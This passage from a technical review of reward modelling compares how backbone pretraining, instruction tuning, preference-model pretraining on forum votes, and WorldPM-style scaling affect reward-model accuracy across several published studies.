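| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 80.2 | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 |

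Meta's instruction tuning added 10.3 points to the regression score, and Tulu's supervised fine-tuning added 11.3. The paper gives the second figure as 15.5%, this time as a true proportion of the pretrained model's score. Replacing Llama 3.1 Instruct with Gemma 2, the best backbone of roughly its size, added only 4.9 points. Some of the difference between chat models that appears to come from pretraining therefore comes from instruction tuning, and the gaps between model families in this study are small enough that instruction tuning could explain them entirely.

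About four-fifths of the gain from Tulu's supervised fine-tuning came from Safety and Chat Hard. The Safety gain makes sense because instruction tuning shows a model which requests a chatbot should turn down. Ordinary web text doesn't show this, and HelpSteer2 mostly teaches what makes an answer helpful. Reasoning improved by less than 7 points, and Chat was already close to its limit after pretraining.

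After supervised fine-tuning, the score fell by 2.6 points with DPO and by another 1.4 with reinforcement learning. This fall is harder to explain, because DPO trains on preferences and might be expected to produce a better backbone for a reward model. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that training for human approval may slightly damage other abilities. The drop also appears with the Bradley–Terry loss, where the score went from 62.1 to 58.6 and then 58.8, but the evidence comes from only one series of models.

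### An estimate of what the backbones had read

Developers rarely disclose their pretraining data, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried to infer it. They took a million documents from GitHub, books, Wikipedia, the research archive arXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each document, they calculated the average log-probability that a model assigned to the first 2,048 tokens, which should be higher if the model trained on that document.

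The researchers added each model's average score on the five kinds of document to the five inputs that the elastic net had kept. The typical error in predicting reward-model accuracy fell by nearly half, from 3.2% to 1.7%, though that is only 1.5 points of accuracy. They don't report which kinds of text made the difference. They could run the analysis on only some of the models, and adding five inputs usually improves a fit to so few models.

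The estimate also reflects how well a model predicts text in general, because a strong language model predicts an encyclopedia article well whether or not that article was in its training set. The improvement might only mean that models that are better at predicting text make better reward models. That would be evidence for the value of pretraining in general, but little evidence about the effect of the pretraining data's composition.

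### The RewardBench 2 runs

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained 120 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and far more data, varying both the backbone and the preference pairs. One dataset, made for Tulu 3, has 270,000 pairs labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other is Skywork's earlier set of 80,000 pairs. RewardBench 2 usually requires a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so chance is 25% and the scores aren't comparable with those on the original RewardBench. The table gives the best model they trained for each combination of backbone and dataset.

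| Backbone (7 to 8 billion parameters) | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, pretraining only | – | – | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5, pretraining only | – | – | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

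Switching among the five chat models on the same data moved the average by 5 to 7 points, and switching the data on the same backbone moved it by 3 to 10, so neither clearly matters more. The training settings can matter more than either. On one backbone and one dataset, changing the learning rate and the number of passes moved the score from 49.8 to 63.5, so a comparison of backbones without a search like Ahrabian's would be close to worthless.

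Whether the backbone or the training data matters more depends on the subject. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 Instruct trained on both datasets scored 71.6, ahead of a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. On factual accuracy, the data mattered more. Every backbone scored 8 to 13 points higher with the Tulu pairs than with the Skywork pairs, while the gap between the best and worst backbone on the same pairs never exceeded about 6 points. A backbone's knowledge evidently helps only if the reward model learns to use it from the training pairs.

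Instruction tuning also helped in these runs, adding 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. In early tests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Wang and colleagues likewise found that the Instruct version was the better starting point. In Malik's runs, about half of the benefit came from questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a reward model should score all the right answers similarly and above the wrong ones. Scores on mathematics and factual accuracy rose by less than 5 points for both models, so pretraining probably provided most of what a reward model needs for those judgments.

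The drop after Tulu's later stages was smaller here and depended on the data. With either dataset alone, the two later versions scored 0.7 to 1.5 points below the one that had only supervised fine-tuning. With both datasets, they scored 0.5 points above it. Repeated runs with the same listed settings can differ by a point, so these runs don't show whether the later stages do any harm.

The two pretrained-only models give the cleanest comparison of pretraining in either study, because they are similar in size and were trained on the same pairs. Qwen beat Llama by 3.3 points, and after instruction tuning the gap was 0.5 points.

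### The effect of a small label set

A reward model trained on only about 10,000 prompts has to rely on what its backbone can already do. Ahrabian and colleagues, whose experiments had already taken about 4,500 GPU hours, acknowledge that larger datasets might change their results.

After training on HelpSteer2, the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 scored 20 points higher on Safety than the pretrained-only version. In Malik's runs, which used about 350,000 pairs, including safety examples, the gap was 7 points. The tests differ, but the most likely explanation is that the larger datasets taught the pretrained model much of what it had missed by skipping instruction tuning.

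Liu and colleagues trained the same three Llama chat models on Skywork's 26 million pairs, and the resulting models' scores on the original RewardBench can be compared with Ahrabian's regression scores.

| Backbone | HelpSteer2 ratings | 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 67.8 | 89.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.7 | 93.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.2 | 96.4 |

The accuracy gap between the smallest and largest backbones shrank from 15.4 points with HelpSteer2 to 6.5 with the 26 million pairs, partly because accuracy was approaching 100%. But the smallest model went from making 1.9 times as many errors as the largest to making 2.8 times as many. More labels made every backbone much better, but whether they made the choice of backbone less important depends on whether one compares the difference in accuracy or the ratio of errors.

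Liu and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse of Ahrabian's experiment, training reward models with one recipe on each of 39 public preference datasets. Scores on RewardBench ran from 51.3 to 88.1, a range of 37 points, compared with 34 points for Ahrabian's 40 backbones under regression. Both ranges depend on the weakest entries, a one-billion-parameter model in Ahrabian's experiment and a set of harmlessness comparisons in Liu's. Still, a study that varies only the backbone or only the labels will find that the factor it varies matters a great deal.

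Labels matter most for judgments that the backbone can't yet make. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two responses people would prefer in situations involving personal information. Before training on the task, models from several families were right 43% to 52% of the time, close to chance. Training on human judgments added 29 to 34 percentage points in every family, and the best result, 83%, came from a model with only 4 billion parameters.

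## Anthropic's 2021 experiment with preference-model pretraining

Paid comparisons are expensive, but people judge each other's writing online for free. They vote on answers to programming questions, upvote Reddit comments and undo bad edits to Wikipedia. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) turned about eight million of these judgements into preference pairs. They trained reward models first on these pairs, a stage they called preference-model pretraining (PMP), and then on a much smaller set of comparisons for a particular task.

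Askell and colleagues wanted better sample efficiency, meaning higher accuracy from the same number of final comparisons. Anthropic had reason to think that good comparisons would become harder to buy. When its contractors chatted with two of its models side by side, they preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time. The researchers attributed this narrow margin to the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly, rather than to the models being equally capable.

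PMP uses a large amount of public text, as pretraining does, but it also trains on human judgements, as the final training on comparisons does. Whether its benefits count as a contribution from pretraining therefore depends on whether they come from the amount of text or from the judgements.

### The three stages

Anthropic trained seven language models, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. None was instruction-tuned before preference-model pretraining (PMP), so their abilities came from pretraining alone, unlike those of the 40 chat models that Ahrabian and colleagues compared.

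| Stage | Data | Amount | Learning rate, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, books, code and other text | 400 billion tokens | 1 |
| PMP | Public votes and edits | 8.3 million pairs | 0.1 |
| Final training | Comparisons for one task | Usually thousands to tens of thousands of pairs | 0.01 |

To measure what PMP added, the researchers also trained reward models on the final comparisons directly after pretraining. Even if every text in PMP had reached the 1,024-token limit, the stage would have used about 34 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as pretraining.

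### Turning votes into pairs

Most of the pairs, 5.8 million, came from Stack Exchange, where users vote answers up or down and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count scored −1. For each question, the researchers then picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. Here is how the rule would treat four invented answers to one question:

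| Answer | Votes | log₂(1 + votes) | Accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3.70, rounded to 4 | Yes | 5 |
| B | 20 | 4.39, rounded to 4 | No | 4 |
| C | 14 | 3.91, rounded to 4 | No | 4 |
| D | −2 | – | No | −1 |

A and B make a valid pair, and A wins despite having fewer votes, because acceptance adds about as much to the score as doubling the vote count. B and C can't form a pair because their scores are equal. Any unaccepted answer with 11 to 21 votes scores 4, so the rounding discards many pairs of popular answers with similar vote counts. A smaller difference is enough at the bottom of the scale, where a single vote separates a score of 0 from a score of 1. Once two scores differ, the size of the gap has no effect, since the Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer won.

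Another 1.1 million pairs came from Reddit. Each pair contained two copies of the same discussion that differed only in the last comment, and the researchers treated the copy whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. They took discussions from forums they considered good and removed comments by bots. They left out a popular forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, because it overlapped with one of their final tasks.

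The last 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia's edit history. When editors undo a change, they sometimes note that they suspected vandalism. Askell and colleagues took the affected part of the page before and after each of these edits and labelled the restored version as better. These labels are probably the most reliable of the three kinds, but a model trained on them mostly learns to spot vandalism, which is easier than choosing between two decent answers.

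Votes are a rough guide to quality. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a reward model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes failed to give its lowest scores to answers written for a different question, though they obviously deserved them. The paper gives noisy votes as one likely cause. Another is that people on Stack Exchange rarely post completely irrelevant answers, so the votes contain few examples of them.

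### Labels in place of rankings

The researchers could have trained on these pairs as they stood, and they did so for comparison. In most of their experiments, they first converted each pair in which A beat B into two new pairs:

GOOD:A > BAD:A

BAD:B > GOOD:B

Anthropic turned each original pair, in which text A ranked above text B, into two new pairs, a step it called binarisation. The first new pair contained A twice, once with the word "GOOD" in front of it and once with "BAD", and training pushed the reward model's score for the "GOOD" version above its score for the "BAD" one. The second pair contained B with the same two labels, and training pushed the score for the "BAD" version above the score for the "GOOD" one. This doubled the number of pairs from 8.3 million to 16.6 million.

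After binarisation, the model never has to compare A with B. For example, it might score A at 0.2 with the "GOOD" label and −0.2 with the "BAD" label, and B at 4 with "GOOD" and 5 with "BAD". It would then rank both new pairs correctly, even though B scores higher than A with either label. The model must learn to recognise which texts people liked, but it doesn't have to rank all texts on a single scale of popularity.

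### Gains at 500 and 5,000 comparisons

Askell and colleagues tested PMP on seven final tasks. One used OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, which they divided into a new split of 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. Another was HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a described event. They turned each HellaSwag question into a comparison by pairing the correct continuation with a wrong one. The other five tasks came from the ETHICS collection. In four, the model makes a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an action is morally acceptable or whether a character shows a given trait. In the fifth, it picks the more pleasant of two situations.

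With 500 final pairs, PMP on all three sources significantly raised average accuracy for the three largest models, those above about 1 billion parameters. It did not appear to help the four smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, PMP still helped the large models, but by less. The smaller models may also have benefited, since a caption elsewhere in the paper mentions similar gains for them.

The researchers published these gains as plots rather than numbers, and averaged accuracy over very different tasks. On three of the ETHICS tasks, questions come in groups and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly, which can magnify a small improvement. For example, a model that answers 80% of single questions correctly would get all of a group of four right 41% of the time if its errors were independent. At 85%, it would do so 52% of the time. The average gain across the seven tasks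 is therefore not a good estimate of the gain in ordinary pairwise accuracy.

The pattern across model sizes is more informative. Small models gained least from the votes, but they should have gained most if the votes mainly taught things that large models had already learned in pretraining. A model therefore seems to need to learn a good deal in pretraining before it can use the votes. Larger models also gained more from pretraining in Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments, although, as in other comparisons across sizes, their greater capacity could explain the result too.

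The gain shrinks between 500 and 5,000 pairs, as one would expect if the model learns some of the same things from votes and final comparisons. On most tasks, the largest model benefited mainly when it was trained on fewer than about 10,000 final pairs.

Part of the gain at 500 pairs may come from PMP having already trained the layer that produces the score on millions of pairs, rather than from anything the model learned about what people like. The researchers updated the weights after every 32 pairs, so a model trained on 500 pairs had been through only about 16 updates. Without PMP, the scoring layer had to be trained almost from scratch in those updates. This head start wouldn't easily explain why small models failed to benefit, since their scoring layers were just as untrained without PMP.

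Each of the three sources helped on a variety of tasks, even tasks that had little in common with the source. PMP on Stack Exchange answers, for example, helped with summaries. Askell and colleagues also tried combining two reward models for summaries, one that had gone through PMP on Reddit and another on Stack Exchange. This added only about half a point of accuracy, though the pair should have been much better than either model alone if the models had learned different things from the two sources.

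### Separating the votes from the text

PMP exposes a model to more text as well as to votes, and either could be the reason it helps. To find out, the researchers varied the loss used in the PMP stage:

total loss = λ × preference loss + μ × language-modelling loss

The preference loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs. The language-modelling loss is the next-token prediction loss from pretraining, applied to the preferred text in each pair. Setting λ or μ to zero removes the corresponding loss. The final stage used both losses for every model.

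| Losses used in PMP | Result compared with skipping PMP |
|---|---|
| Language modelling only | About the same |
| Preference only | Better with few final pairs, worse with more |
| Both | Better throughout |

Askell and colleagues show these results for preference-model pretraining on Reddit followed by training on summaries or HellaSwag, and they saw the same pattern with their other data.

Language modelling alone made little difference, so the reward models' improvement doesn't come from exposure to more forum text. That isn't surprising, because the pretraining data already included text from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, and a model trained on 400 billion tokens had little to gain from a few more. If the researchers used binarised pairs here, as they did by default, the control may be stronger than it looks. The preferred texts would have been "GOOD:A" and "BAD:B", so the model trained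 only on language modelling would have seen which comments people liked. Since it still gained little, it would have needed practice at comparing texts as well.

PMP with the preference loss alone did worse in the long run than no PMP. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on votes learns superficial cues, such as text length or the frequency of certain words, which predict votes but not the final labels. They suggest that predicting the text as well would force the model to keep track of what the text means. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supports the claim about superficial cues. It found that reward models trained on forum votes relied too heavily on length and formatting early in training, and less so as they saw more data.

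A different explanation is that millions of updates on the preference loss reduce some of the language ability gained in pretraining, and that continued language modelling preserves it. The experiment can't distinguish this from the superficial-cues explanation. Under both explanations, votes help only if the model keeps using its knowledge of language.

The results suggest that the gain from PMP comes mainly from human judgements, even though these were made by unpaid members of the public rather than raters. Calling the stage "pretraining" can hide this. A reward model that has been through PMP on public votes has effectively trained on millions of preference labels, so its accuracy with 500 final pairs is weak evidence of what a pretrained language model can do with only 500 labels.

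Another experiment complicates that conclusion. The researchers kept the more popular comment from each Reddit pair and replaced the other with one written by a language model of about 3 billion parameters. Compared with PMP on the original pairs, PMP on the modified pairs helped much more on HellaSwag and somewhat more on summaries. Results on the ETHICS tasks were mixed.

In these pairs, a model can find the winner by telling human writing from machine writing, without judging which comment people would like more. That skill also helps in the two tasks that improved. Every wrong answer in HellaSwag is machine-written, as are many of the summaries, while the ETHICS tasks contain no machine-written text. Some of what a PMP stage teaches may therefore be how to spot features of the final test data rather than what people prefer.

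### Why the wrong ranking can do harm

Binarised pairs gave higher final accuracy than the original ranked pairs, on average by about 5 points with 500 final pairs and 2 points with 5,000, though the difference varied a lot between tasks. The advantage of binarised pairs surprised some of the researchers because the final tasks include rankings, so practice at ranking might seem likely to help.

The Anthropic researchers' explanation is that a model trained on ranked pairs learns a definite order, such as the order of popularity on Stack Exchange. If people rank summaries by other criteria, the model has to unlearn that order first. A model that has only learned to match texts with the labels "GOOD" and "BAD" has less to unlearn.

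Anthropic's researchers tested this with an artificial task that has no language in it. They put all 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters, from AA to ZZ, in a random order. Each pair consisted of two combinations, each repeated several times, and the one earlier in the order won. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict whether AC beats PQ, so it can learn the order only from the pairs.

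For the preference-model pretraining (PMP) stage, Anthropic's researchers made four scrambled versions of the true order by swapping randomly chosen combinations. They then trained each model on the true order and measured how quickly it learned. The last two columns of the table estimate how much of the true order survives in each version, based on the number of swaps.

| Random swaps | Combinations moved | Pairs still in the right order |
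|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 98% |
| 40 | 11% | 93% |
| 160 | 38% | 77% |
| 640 | 85% | 55% |

The more scrambled the order in PMP, the more final pairs the model needed to learn the true order. Past some level of scrambling, it learned more slowly than a model that had skipped PMP. With 640 swaps, the scrambled order still agrees with the true one on slightly more than half of all pairs, while an unrelated order would agree on half. So votes can do harm even if they are almost unrelated to raters' preferences rather than opposed to them.

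A fifth model learned only labels in its PMP stage, which marked the first half of the true order "GOOD" and the second half "BAD". It then learned the true order about as efficiently as the model that had started from the version with 40 swaps, even though the labels gave it much less information. Someone who knew only which half each combination belonged to, and guessed when two came from the same half, would order 75% of pairs correctly, compared with about 93% for someone who had memorised the order with 40 swaps.

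The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can occur, but there are reasons to doubt that it accounts for all of the 5 points. The artificial labels were perfectly consistent, because each combination was always "GOOD" or always "BAD". Labels in binarised Stack Exchange data are less consistent, because an answer with a score of 3 is "GOOD" if its rival scored 1 and "BAD" if its rival scored 5.

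The format of the final tasks may also favour binarisation. For the four yes-or-no ETHICS tasks, the researchers made pairs by attaching a right and a wrong label to the same text, which is almost what binarisation does. A model pretrained on millions of binarised pairs has therefore already been trained to choose the label that suits a text, as four of the seven final tasks require. For comparisons between two different responses, which most reward models have to make, the advantage could be smaller than the average.

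### How far the results reach

Only the summarisation task consists of human raters' comparisons between two responses. The others have answers that somebody wrote or marked as correct. Those tasks can show whether PMP transfers to distant tasks, but they don't measure how well a reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer.

The researchers also tested each model on the same kind of data as its final training data. A chatbot's reward model has to score answers that increasingly differ from the ones raters saw, because reinforcement learning changes how the chatbot writes. PMP might help more with those answers than it did in these tests, because it covers a much wider range of text. It might also help less, if the model scores them using patterns it learned from votes.

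The comparison between models with and without PMP also depends on training settings. Askell and colleagues used the same low learning rate for both in the final stage. A low rate suits a model that only needs small corrections, but a model that has never produced a score might have learned faster with a higher one. Training settings mattered a great deal in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 runs, so testing several learning rates for both kinds of model would have made the gains from PMP more convincing, particularly at 500 pairs.

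In the PMP stage, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had a higher loss on held-out votes and edits than the trend among smaller models predicted. The researchers didn't know why. The model might have needed more pairs or better settings, or it might have come close to the limit set by the randomness of the votes, in which case a still larger model would gain little from the same data. Even so, it transferred to the final tasks significantly better than the smaller models, so the loss in the PMP stage is an unreliable guide to how much PMP will help later.

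### PMP in later reward models

Bai and colleagues used PMP, with the same mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia pairs, for every reward model behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, so the models' accuracies can't show how much it contributed. The assistant's static dataset had 96,000 helpfulness comparisons, far more than the 5,000 at which the gain had already shrunk in 2021.

The 2021 results also make PMP an unlikely reason why larger backbones helped Bai and colleagues so much less than they had helped OpenAI. Askell and colleagues found that PMP helped large models and did little for small ones, which should increase the gain from size. PMP's effect might be different with a hundred thousand comparisons, but the difference between the tasks now looks like a better explanation.

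Alibaba adopted the method for its first Qwen models. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives the accuracy of a reward model after PMP alone and after final training on Alibaba's own human labels.

| Test comparisons | After PMP | After final training |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's, answers from models before reinforcement learning | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| Alibaba's, answers from models after reinforcement learning | 61.6 | 69.7 |
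| Anthropic's helpfulness data, first set | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data, later set | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| OpenAI's summaries | 69.6 | 70.0 |
| SHP, human-written responses | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| PRM800K, steps in maths solutions | 70.6 | 70.5 |

Training on the final labels raised accuracy by 12 and 8 points on Alibaba's own comparisons, but added almost nothing elsewhere and slightly lowered accuracy on Anthropic's data. The model seems to have had most of its general ability to predict preferences before this training, and to have learned from the final labels what Alibaba's raters wanted from Qwen's answers.

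It is unclear how much of that ability came from pretraining or public votes, because the report describes its PMP data only as a vast set of comparisons. The 76.5% on Anthropic's first set looks high for a model that had never seen such data. Bai and colleagues' formula predicts about 72% for a 100-billion-parameter reward model trained on 80,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, though the test sets aren't identical. Alibaba may well have included Anthropic's published comparisons in the PMP stage.

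Other developers have kept the extra stage but changed the data used in it. The Chinese company 01.AI took the PMP data for Yi-Lightning, its 2024 chatbot, from public preference datasets. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the developers trained a separate reward model on each dataset and kept only the datasets whose models did well on the company's internal tests.

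## WorldPM: fifteen million forum comparisons and backbones up to 72 billion parameters

Askell and colleagues found that preference-model pretraining on public votes helped mainly when final comparisons were scarce. In 2025, Wang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University tried the method again with nearly twice as many pairs, newer backbones and a wide range of outside tests. They called the result WorldPM, short for World Preference Modeling. They wanted to know whether a reward model keeps improving as it trains on more votes, and whether votes still help a developer who already has hundreds of thousands of final comparisons.

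### Choosing a forum

Wang and colleagues first compared Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora. From each forum they took 800,000 pairs of replies to the same post and labelled the reply with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. They trained a separate copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on each set. For reference, the last column of the table shows results for ArmoRM, an established open reward model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 backbone.

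| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Right answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

The human votes come from Chatbot Arena. "Right answers" is an average over five sets of questions with checkable answers, each pairing a correct response with an incorrect one. RMB's labels come mainly from GPT-4, with some human checking. RM-Bench covers safety and errors in chat, code and mathematics.

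The model trained on Stack Exchange data beat those trained on the other two forums on every test. It also beat ArmoRM on two of the five tests, though the comparison is loose because the models have different backbones. Training on Reddit votes had helped in Anthropic's experiments, but here the resulting model was only 5 points better than chance at predicting what Chatbot Arena users prefer.

Models trained only on the mathematics board, only on the programming site Stack Overflow, or only on the remaining 170 or so boards did about as well as one trained on the whole of Stack Exchange, even on general chat. Wang and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are much the same whatever the topic. But mathematics answers can hardly have taught a model what makes a good cover letter. It probably learned from the votes to reward qualities such as correctness and relevance, and relied on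 its pretraining to recognise them in other subjects.

The voting margin made no consistent difference either. Training on pairs whose replies were only one or two votes apart gave the lowest RewardBench score (79.9, compared with 84.2 to 85.5 for wider margins) but the highest RM-Bench score.

Quora's poor result improved when the researchers removed every pair on which Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the voters. Training on the remaining pairs raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4%, level with Stack Exchange, where the same filter added only half a point. Quora's votes may be noisier than Stack Exchange's, but the filtered data also reflect the larger model's judgement, because every remaining label is one that model would have chosen.

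Another test supports this second explanation. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on forum pairs where the filtering model and the voters disagreed, keeping the voters' labels. It scored 16% to 20% on RewardBench, far below chance. Every label contradicted the filtering model's choice, so the new model had in effect learned to reverse the filtering model's judgements. Wang and colleagues decided against filtering because they wanted to model forum users' preferences rather than another reward model's.

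### Fifteen million pairs at three sizes

For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs they had collected from Stack Exchange. Each model went through the pairs once, in batches of 10,000. The pairs totaled about 30 billion tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the 18 trillion that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5's pretraining.

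They then measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets at intervals during training. None of these sets came from Stack Exchange.

| Test sets | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws (3 sets) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Right and wrong answers (6 sets) | No improvement on any | Falls slightly on two, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all |
| Preferences of people or GPT-4 (3 sets) | No steady fall | No steady fall | No steady fall |

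The planted-flaw tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. Loss on these tests fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same proportion. Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models overrate polished but faulty answers partly because they have been trained on too little data.

The tests with right and wrong answers cover programming, mathematics, science questions and following precise instructions. The smallest backbone learned nothing useful for these tests from 15 million votes. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while the largest model improved throughout. This is probably because voters on technical sites tend to reward correct answers, and a model can learn that pattern only if it can distinguish correct answers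 from wrong ones. A small model has to fit the votes using other features, such as length or tone, which don't help on these tests.

This fits the Skywork results, in which small backbones lagged most on factuality even after training on 26 million pairs. As in other comparisons across sizes, greater capacity could also explain part of the result. Tuning may account for some of the difference too, because Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three sizes after testing alternatives only on the 7-billion-parameter model.

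The largest model's training loss also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, as its gradients (the signals that determine each weight update) spiked. The WorldPM paper calls this a "moment of epiphany" and suggests that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. However, it happened in a single run, and an ordinary quirk of optimisation could produce the same pattern.

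### Why preferences did not follow

The three remaining sets contain judgements without a single right answer: Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's expert ratings and GPT-4's choices between helpful responses. They are the closest of the twelve sets to what a chatbot's reward model has to predict, and training on more forum votes did not steadily reduce the loss on any of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse than the other two, but the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models performed similarly.

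Part of this could come from measuring loss instead of accuracy. Suppose a model agrees with 65% of the votes in a test set. If its two scores for each pair always differ by 0.6, its average loss is 0.65. If further training widens every gap to 3, the model still agrees with 65% of the votes, but its loss rises to 1.10 because it is now more confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on style. Early in training, WorldPM relied heavily on length. It was already 82% accurate on held-out forum pairs where voters had preferred the longer reply, but 57% accurate where they had preferred the shorter one. A model that always chose the longer reply would score 100% and 0%, so WorldPM had already learned something besides length, but it favoured long replies more strongly than the voters did. With more training, accuracy held steady on the first group and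 rose slowly on the second. The larger models depended less on length and formatting.

A model that has lost its taste for long answers may do worse on a test whose judges like them. To check this, the researchers measured four features of each response: its length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two responses by their sum, so a 400-token answer against a 200-token one gives 200/600, or 0.33, before a final rescaling. They then combined these differences with the reward model's scores:

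adjusted gap = α × (score of A − score of B) + β₁ × (length difference) + β₂ × (list difference) + β₃ × (heading difference) + β₄ × (bold difference)

They chose α and the four β values to best fit each test set's labels. If the judges in a test set like long answers, β₁ is positive and adds a preference for length that the reward model lacks. The researchers call this style control.

Style control changed the results substantially on the Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's choices, and its effect grew with more training and larger backbones, as the paper's explanation implies. With style controlled, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human-labelled sets but did not quite beat it on GPT-4's choices. Larger backbones therefore seem to predict preferences better once length and formatting are controlled for.

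More votes still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain why. Overconfidence can't be the whole reason, because fitting α rescales the scores, which corrects gaps that are too wide. Style is an especially poor explanation for HelpSteer2, where the loss didn't fall and style control made almost no difference. Qwen's developers suggest in the *WorldPM-72B* model card that a subjective judgement averages many qualities, and that WorldPM improves on some while getting worse on others. HelpSteer2's separate ratings give this some support, because the loss rose on verbosity and complexity, the two most closely tied to length. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with qualities unrelated to style.

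The researchers also had a Qwen chat model write 256 responses to each prompt, used copies of WorldPM saved at different points in training to pick the best, and had an AI judge assess the picks. The chosen answers grew shorter as training went on. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose instructions tell the judge to value concise answers, results improved until WorldPM had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the instructions ask only for the best output from a human perspective, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 600,000 pairs. The best number of training pairs therefore depends partly on the judge's instructions.

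### Gains with 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 labels

WorldPM is mainly meant as a starting point for training on other labels. Wang and colleagues trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets, starting either from WorldPM or directly from Qwen2.5. The datasets were HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs, labeled by GPT-4), and a collection from the open-source project RLHFlow (about 800,000 pairs).

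Each cell in the table gives accuracy under style control, first without WorldPM and then with it. MATH uses competition problems, and OffsetBias is one of the planted-flaw tests.

| Backbone and test | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion: human votes | 63.3 → 64.9 | 63.2 → 63.9 | 66.2 → 66.8 |
| 7 billion: RewardBench reasoning | 88.0 → 96.4 | 92.4 → 95.4 | 95.9 → 96.8 |
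| 7 billion: MATH | 71.0 → 71.6 | 71.8 → 74.4 | 79.0 → 80.2 |
| 7 billion: OffsetBias | 78.9 → 86.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 85.7 |
| 7 billion: RewardBench safety | 90.7 → 94.5 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 90.9 → 92.0 |
| 72 billion: human votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| 72 billion: RewardBench reasoning | 96.7 → 98.3 | 96.3 → 97.5 | 97.5 → 98.2 |
| 72 billion: MATH | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
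| 72 billion: OffsetBias | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| 72 billion: RewardBench safety | 92.0 → 93.5 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 92.1 → 92.0 |

The percentages that Wang and colleagues print beside these results are relative to the score without WorldPM. For instance, they list the rise from 88.0 to 96.4, which is 8.4 points, as 9.57%. The gains "exceeding 5%" in the abstract are also relative.

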